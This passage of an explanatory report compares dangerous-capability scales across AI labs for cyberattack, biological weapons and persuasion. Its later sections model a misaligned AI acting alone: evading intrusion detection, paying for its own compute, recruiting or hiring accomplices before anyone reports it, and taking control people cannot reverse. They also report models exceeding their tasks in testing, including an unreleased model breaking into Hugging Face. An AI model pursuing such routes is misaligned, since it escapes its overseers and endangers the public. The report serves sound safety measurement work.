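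The higher levels aren't equivalent across domains either. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit breaks into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Plenty of criminals would use it, whereas few people would try to make a biological weapon. Like the uplift ratio, the definitions leave out how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each success would do. OpenAI mentioned millions of deaths when explaining the critical level for CBRN, but gave no figure for cyberattack or persuasion.

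OpenAI did respond to each level in the same way across categories. A high grade in any category blocked release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. A company can reasonably treat two risks with equal caution without believing they are equally large, so the shared label is better read as a rule for action than as a measurement.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company kept biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, and made AI self-improvement a category of its own. It also reduced the capability scale to two levels: high, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and critical, for those that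 could open new ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet for the company to track it in this way:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold.
4. Net new: people couldn't have caused it with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost.
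5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly prevent or repair it once the process has begun.

OpenAI's announcement didn't specify which of these criteria persuasion failed. Measurability is the strongest candidate. Researchers can measure a change of opinion precisely, but it may not track harm, and in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues it didn't even track signatures. It's less clear whether persuasion fails the fifth criterion, because propaganda usually works slowly, but a country can't easily undo an election. The fourth is a weak reason for removing persuasion. Campaigns could always hire persuaders, but the criterion also counts cost, and OpenAI was originally concerned about persuasion because AI brought its cost close to zero.

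*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reports some of the criticism of the decision. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their policies just as their models came close to posing them.

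An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking, so OpenAI can reasonably handle it through its terms of service.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. AI systems have since outperformed elite debaters, which supports Bogen's concern about timing. But nobody can tell whether those systems would have reached "High" on the 2023 scale, because that level was defined by comparison with a "country-wide change agent", whose persuasiveness nobody has measured. OpenAI could have replaced the definition with one that testers could use, such as a lead over professional campaigners in a randomised trial. Instead, it removed the category and so stopped publishing persuasion grades.

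### What happens at the top of the scale

In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had graded earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as high. By September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to reach the critical level. The company released the model two days later.

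The definitions of critical and high both changed between 2023 and 2025. For critical, the 2023 version required a model to develop zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires them only "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model can also reach critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack. For high, the 2023 version required exploits or attacks against hardened targets, while the 2025 version requires either automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A high grade from 2026 is therefore not directly comparable with a high grade under the original scale.

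The rules for critical models also changed. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a critical model only if safeguards reduced its risk by two levels, to medium. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without setting a level the risk must fall to. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the measures for Astra included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything it did internally. An outsider can't tell from the grade alone whether a model has been released.

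The scale also has no level above critical, so if Astra's successor is far better at hacking, both will have the same grade. A time horizon or a cost per exploit could at least show that the successor was ahead, although neither is easy to measure for models this capable.

OpenAI has begun to replace the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as developments that highlighted the growing risks. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated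 what the model could do. Capability levels determine which models get expensive safeguards, so underestimating a model can leave it without them. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to computing costs.

### Three current systems compared

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out a second set of levels for the company and explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, in April 2026. In China, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, developed a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Shanghai AI Lab applied it to 18 models and seven areas of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

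| System | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers for CBRN | No tiers |
| Google, 2026 | One critical level | One critical level and one lower level for CBRN | One critical level, described as exploratory |
| Shanghai AI Lab, results from 2025 | No model past the yellow line | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Most models yellow |

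OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release, especially for influence operations. This is a reasonable view of where to put safeguards, but it leaves harmful manipulation without a tier to compare with those for hacking or biology.

The governance framework's top two tiers for cyberattack and CBRN closely follow the high and critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, often word for word. But its threshold for severe harm, much like SB 53's, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework's is at least 20 times higher in deaths and 100 times higher in money. Almost the same capability descriptions are therefore used for harms of very different sizes. A model might well help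 someone kill 50 people before it could help a novice make a biological weapon, so if the tiers suit the larger harm, they are probably too high for the smaller one.

The lowest tier, Tier 1, is very broad. For CBRN, it includes both a model that is no better than a search engine and one that gives experts minor uplift, which the 2023 scale would have rated low and medium respectively. Two Tier 1 models may differ more from each other than a strong Tier 1 model differs from a weak Tier 2 model.

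Google's definitions come closest to a common metric because all three require "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives uplift to people with low to medium resources, the cyber level if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks, and the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations.

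If Google used one figure for severe scale, a critical level would mean roughly the same minimum harm in each domain, but the framework gives no figure, so outsiders can't check whether it did. Google acknowledges that its research on manipulation is at an early stage and that the critical level for manipulation may change substantially.

Google recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach any of the three capability levels, but for different reasons. Defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, which is a reason for strong protection, but the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattack, Google expects automated defence to limit the damage from a stolen model. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly and society to have ways to resist. Google weighed each risk against the downsides of protection,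 so the equal security levels don't imply that the risks are equal.

Persuasion looked the most advanced capability in both the Chinese assessment and OpenAI's grades for GPT-4o. Shanghai AI Lab treats a significant shift of opinion as evidence of successful persuasion, whereas its hardest cyber test required models to analyse a flaw and build a working exploit without help. Ordinary crowd workers can shift opinions, but few of them could write an exploit. The lab's results are from July 2025, and the cyber grades would surely be higher now.

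Some of the biological tests combined a model's knowledge of dangerous substances with how often it refused to share that knowledge. A developer could improve such a result by training the model to refuse more, without reducing what it knows. By contrast, OpenAI planned in 2023 to test models without safeguards so that it could measure capability separately from refusals. A yellow zone and a medium grade may therefore describe different properties of the same model.

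Uncertainty can also raise a grade. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, and Shanghai AI Lab's biological result follows the same reasoning. This is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it makes grades harder to compare. Suppose a model is equally far below the threshold in hacking and biology. Testers can watch it fail to attack a simulated network, but in biology they must rely on proxy tasks. The model might then get a higher grade for biology because the evidence is weaker.

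### Scores against human experts

Ranking models against human experts avoids vague descriptions such as "meaningful assistance". In the best-known result, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, where each expert answered questions in their own specialty. The experts averaged about 22% and o3 scored about 44%, so it still got more than half the questions wrong.

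The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also compares models in biology and chemistry with people who have PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

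Like uplift ratios, these percentages have a ceiling that depends on the baseline. A perfect score would be 163% better than the expert baseline of 38% in biology, but only 108% better than the baseline of 48% in chemistry, so a model that answered everything correctly would seem further ahead of experts in biology.

Outscoring experts on questions also doesn't mean a model can do their job. In the same testing, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA, but struggled to complete the design, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order. A competent specialist who got the facts right would be unlikely to fail at the design so often.

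For cyberattack, the UK AI Security Institute grades each task by the experience a person would need to complete it, rather than comparing models' scores with those of a group of experts. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of experience, and expert tasks at least ten. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By 2025, the best completed half, and a model had completed an expert task for the first time.

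A human expert would rarely fail half the apprentice tasks. Tasks rank differently in difficulty for AI than for people, so "expert-level" describes the hardest task a model has completed and doesn't mean that the model can replace an expert. The results also become outdated quickly. In the trends report, models rarely got past the first of three early stages in one of AISI's simulated attacks. By spring 2026, AISI had found two models that could complete one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second.

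For persuasion, the trends report gives percentage points of opinion change without an expert baseline. The later experiment used elite debaters as a baseline, and AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as they were. The similarity between this ratio and the 1.9 for fixing failed experiments means little, because the maximum test score limits the second ratio to 2.3.

### Why percentiles from different groups don't match

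A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. Suppose ordinary people average 50 on some test with a standard deviation of 10, and experts average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an AI that scores 65 is at the 93rd percentile of ordinary people and the 16th percentile of experts.

Equal percentiles can correspond to very different gaps in ability, even within the same group of people. An American man at the 90th percentile for height is about 5% taller than the median man, while an American household at the 90th percentile for wealth has roughly ten times the median wealth. If persuasive skill varies as little as height and hacking skill varies as much as wealth, an AI at the 90th percentile in both would be slightly better than a typical persuader and far better than a typical hacker.

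OpenAI's persuasion tests also ranked models by percentile, but comparing that ranking with the 94th percentile in virology does not show that AI was further ahead in virology. OpenAI had models write replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and human raters compared the replies with those of forum users. The o1 system card placed o1 and GPT-4o at about the 80th to 90th percentile.

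One reason is that anyone can post on Reddit, while virologists have years of training. Another is that the virology figure is a share of people, whereas the ChangeMyView figure is the probability that raters find a given reply from the model more persuasive than a given reply from a person. Even a very good writer sometimes loses such a comparison.

A model can rank much higher against human writers than against their individual replies. Suppose the model's replies score 1.5 standard deviations higher than people's on average, and vary by the same amount. A reply from the model then beats a randomly chosen human reply 86% of the time. But much of the variation among human replies is between better and worse replies by the same writer. If writers' averages vary only half as much as single replies do, the model's average is higher than that of 99.9% of writers.

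Small samples add uncertainty. If a model outscores 47 of 50 experts, its percentile is 94, but the 95% interval for the wider population of experts runs from about 84 to 98. Once a model outscores every expert in the sample, the percentile can't show further progress.

Ranking models against one reference group in all three domains, such as all adults, would solve only part of the problem, because even a mediocre model would outscore almost everyone at hacking and virology but not at persuasion. Ranking them against specialists would require deciding which virologists, hackers and campaigners are equally expert. Years of experience could be the standard, but ten years of practice may improve a hacker much more than a canvasser.

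### What a merged index can add

A merged index combines many benchmarks into one score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Its statistical model resembles METR's curve for time horizons, but it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores themselves, without human times:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of the AI model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $a_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 100 and a hard one 120, both with a slope of 0.1. An AI with a capability of 110 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. An AI with a capability of 130 should score 95% and 73%.

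If testers gave the weaker AI only the easy benchmark and the stronger AI only the hard one, both would score 73%. The index can still separate them, provided enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder one is. This is its main advantage, because it lets the index track progress over several years, even though individual benchmarks become too easy and few models are tested on all of them.

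Like other scores inferred from test answers, the index is an interval scale at best, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. A ten-point gap means the same thing anywhere on the index, but it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of opinion change, successful hacking or laboratory work.

The choice of benchmark can also change how models compare. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged four months behind the best closed ones on a merged index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which covers subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. On METR's time horizons, the gap was up to eight months. The institute suggests that developers of open models may train more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that their models may struggle more with long tasks. Hacking depends on long tasks, so the merged index could understate how far open models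 lag in hacking.

Dangerous abilities can also improve while general ability stays the same. For example, the reply-selection method that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested made a small model much more persuasive. In cybersecurity, AISI raised an existing model's success rate by almost 10 percentage points by giving it better instructions and tools. An index based on general benchmarks would probably not have shown either change.

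A general index is still useful for spotting exceptions. Researchers could plot each model's results in hacking, biology and persuasion against its general capability, with a line for each domain showing the result that general capability predicts. A model far above the line in one domain would have some special strength there, and testers could concentrate on it.

Researchers could also build a separate index for each domain and express the scores in months of progress. For example, a new model might be ten months ahead of the previous trend in hacking and two months ahead in persuasion. This is a fair way to compare how surprising each advance is, because both are measured in the same unit. But if AI typically improves a lot at hacking each year and barely improves at persuasion, a ten-month lead would matter far less in persuasion than in hacking.

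## Measuring an AI that acts for itself

Most of the metrics so far assume that the AI is helping a person who wants to do harm. But a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could itself be the attacker. The main worry is that it would seek power, because money, computing and influence are useful for almost any goal. Persuasion, hacking and weapons are all possible ways to get them.

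Most of Karnofsky's tripwires describe an AI helping a person or group, such as a novice or a state weapons programme. He also assumes that the AI is like a remote worker, able to write code and hold conversations but not to do work that relies on physical presence or relationships. An AI acting for itself would have to stay within that limit or find people to do such work for it.

### Performance without a user

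Uplift is undefined without a user. The closest replacement is what the AI achieves alone divided by what a skilled human team achieves without AI. The three-condition experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend includes a test of the AI alone, which would supply the numerator. Uplift results can understate what an AI can do alone, because users working with a model sometimes do worse than the model by itself, as novices did on Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test.

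Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, so their results overstate what a member of the public could do with the released model. The same results may be closer to what a misaligned AI could do, because training a model to refuse harmful requests might not restrain it when it acts on its own goals. Separate filters and monitoring could still stop it.

The number of attempts is also distributed differently when the actors are copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of attempting an attack this year. On average there will be one attempt, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model are running, and there is a 0.1% chance that training gave the model a goal that would lead every copy to attack. The average is still one attempt, but it comes from a 0.1% chance of 1,000 attempts at once. Multiplying the number of actors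 by each one's chance of attempting an attack gives the same answer in both cases, so it hides this difference.

Capability tests don't measure how likely a model is to try, but an accident at AISI gives some evidence. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs of a hacking test, AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The agents hadn't escaped from the test environment, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access, but nobody had specifically prompted them to behave this way. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The accident shows that an agent's actions can depart from what its operator intended, though going beyond an assigned task is not the same as seeking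 power.

### Networks attacked from start to finish

Early tests of autonomy found little to worry about. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested whether four agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, but the researchers warned that the tests couldn't rule out these abilities in the next generation of models.

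In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed the simulated company network and, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second AISI range called Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. But both networks were undefended, and their designers had planted a weak route in each for the AI to find.

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no planted route. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they were given only that objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

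| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. This ability matters more for an AI acting alone than for one with an expert user, who could supply the ideas when known techniques fail.

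The range was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways. It had automated protection but no security team to respond, some standard Windows defences were off, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The next version will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. But the range also had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

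Nobody appears to have published a human team's result on Zero Energy, so the ratio of AI to human performance is unknown. Some coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building it. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result gives no uplift ratio either.

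Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits. The model succeeded every time on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. It also failed against fully hardened targets. A criminal who can attack many firms may accept getting caught half the time, but a misaligned AI might lose everything the first time its developer notices, so its score for avoiding detection could matter more than its success rate.

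### Time under observation

The time horizon needs the least adjustment of all the metrics because testers already measure it with the AI working alone. However, the AI has to complete the task without help. If a person restarts a stalled program or points out a mistake, the result measures what the AI and the person can do together. Testers also supply the goal, the computer and the means to keep running, and a misaligned AI might have to secure the computer and the means to keep running for itself.

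The usual 50% success rate is also too low a standard for an attacker that gets only one chance. With METR's slope of 0.6 for software tasks, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. The curve is unreliable so far from the middle, and the slope may differ for newer models or for hacking, but a model with a long 50% horizon may be nearly certain to succeed only on much shorter tasks. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

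Time horizons measure how long a task takes people, but an AI's chance of avoiding detection also depends on how long the task takes the AI. Suppose monitors have a 5% chance of noticing an intrusion in each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would go unnoticed 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, only 11% of the time. The two models have the same success rate on this range, but under these assumptions GPT-6.2 Astra would be four times as likely to finish undetected.

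### Computing the AI must first obtain

The cost of an attack constrains an AI that owns nothing differently from a human criminal. A criminal who can afford $168 can pay for a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A misaligned AI running on its developer's computers might spend no money, but the developer could be tracking the computing it used. Outside those computers, it would have to earn or steal enough to keep running, or persuade someone to provide it.

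An AI acting for itself may spend less on an attack than on the hardware it runs on. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one attempt at an AISI cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An AI that wants to keep itself running can hand some tasks to a cheaper model, as a human attacker would, but it still needs enough hardware to run its own model.

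A useful measure would therefore be how much an AI can earn without help for each dollar of computing it uses. If it earns less than $1, it uses up whatever it started with, and if it earns more, it can in principle expand. The smart-contract search with GPT-5 would have earned about $1.06 per dollar, but people had built the search system, so the AI might not have broken even alone. The measure also does not account for whether anyone would notice the earnings and freeze them.

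### Control as an outcome

Expected deaths can rank an AI's plans in the wrong order. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of giving an AI lasting control of a country's power grid and data centres, with no deaths in the first year. Another has a 1% chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. The first plan has zero expected deaths for the year and the second has 10,000. But the epidemic might weaken the AI, which still depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips.

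One could count the deaths that might follow once the AI had control. If there were then a 10% chance that it killed all eight billion people, the first plan would have eight million expected deaths, 800 times as many as the second. The ranking would depend almost entirely on the 10%, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. Counting deaths would also leave out the harm if the AI killed nobody but people could never again overrule it.

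OpenAI's governance framework has the same difficulty. It describes loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but its threshold for severe harm is measured in deaths and dollars. An AI could make itself impossible to correct well before it caused that much harm. The framework's tiers for loss of control are based on what a model can do, up to gaining resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

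A more direct measure would record which systems the AI controls and how long people would need to take them back. Hours have a true zero, so if two AIs control the same system, one that people can remove in two hours has half the hold of one they need four hours to remove. Comparing control of a bank with control of a laboratory would still require judging which matters more.

SaferAI, which built the numerical models of cyberattacks, is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. Its researchers accept that loss of control is very different from nuclear safety, the field that inspired their method. For cyberattacks, they could at least start from known kinds of attack and yearly losses, but there is no comparable history of AI systems taking control from people.

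### Work that needs human hands

Zero Energy appears to have no laboratory equivalent. The top tier for biological weapons in OpenAI's governance framework includes a model that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process "without human intervention" when connected to equipment, but this is a threshold rather than a test result.

A safe test could give an AI a harmless target, a budget and an automated laboratory. Technicians could do any remaining manual work, following the AI's instructions exactly and adding no ideas. Testers would count how often the work stopped because it needed human judgement. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured something different, because its participants were novices. An AI acting alone might instead hire someone who already had the skills, so the trial's low completion rate could understate what such an AI could achieve. But a skilled person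 would be more likely to recognise a dangerous project and refuse.

Persuasion trials are a similarly poor guide to recruitment, because an AI seeking accomplices needs a few people to do something difficult or risky and keep quiet about it, rather than a shift in average opinion. The petition experiments come closer because they measured an action, but signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk.

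An AI's success in recruiting help depends on how many people agree compared with how many report it. Suppose 1% of the people an AI approaches agree to help, 5% report it and the rest ignore it. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is 1 in 6, or 17%, however many people the AI can reach. Doubling the share who agree raises this to 2 in 7, or 29%, as does halving the share who report it. A test of opinion change would measure neither share. Researchers could study this safely by asking volunteers to keep a harmless rule, then recording how many break it when an AI asks and how many report the request.

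An AI with money might not need to persuade people to help it, because it could hire them. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks such as collecting a package, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. That figure comes from the company's own marketing, and a profile isn't the same as an available worker. It also doesn't measure how often AI agents succeed in hiring people or whether they could direct a long technical project.

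### When one route depends on another

Suppose an AI's plan requires both access to a computer system and human accomplices. Model A has a 90% chance of getting access and a 10% chance of finding accomplices. Model B has a 50% chance of each. If the two steps are independent, the chance that the plan succeeds is the product:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{accomplices})$$

If either step alone would be enough, the AI fails only when both fail:

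$$P(\text{either}) = 1 - (1 - P(\text{access})) \times (1 - P(\text{accomplices}))$$

| Model | Access | Accomplices | Sum of scores | Plan needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 100 | 9% | 91% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 100 | 25% | 75% |

The two models' scores add up to the same total, but B is almost three times as likely as A to succeed when the plan needs both steps, while A is more likely to succeed when either step is enough. Ranking the models on each score therefore can't show which is more dangerous unless we also know whether the plan needs both steps or only one.

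When a plan needs both access and accomplices, its chance of success can't exceed that of the less likely step. Even if A became certain to get access, its chance of success would rise only from 9% to 10%, whereas doubling its chance of finding accomplices would raise the total to 18%. A small improvement in recruitment could therefore add far more danger of this kind than a large jump in hacking scores.

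The counterargument is that an AI can often substitute one method for another. It might persuade an employee to grant access that it couldn't get by hacking, or use stolen money to hire people it couldn't persuade. Robots could replace some laboratory workers. If such substitutions are common, a model's strongest skill matters most, and a very high score in one domain is alarming even when the others are low.

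Substitution also changes how much defenders gain from blocking a route. If A needs both steps, preventing it from recruiting accomplices stops the plan. If either step is enough, the same measure only lowers A's chance of success from 91% to 90%.

The steps are unlikely to be independent. Access to a company's messages could reveal who might be willing to help, and an accomplice could make the next intrusion easier. But a failed approach to one employee could lead the company to tighten security everywhere. Testers could measure these links by combining the tasks, for example in a simulated company staffed by volunteers who can help the AI, refuse or report it. This would give a success rate for the whole plan, including the times when the AI switched routes, but the rate would apply only to that company and those routes.
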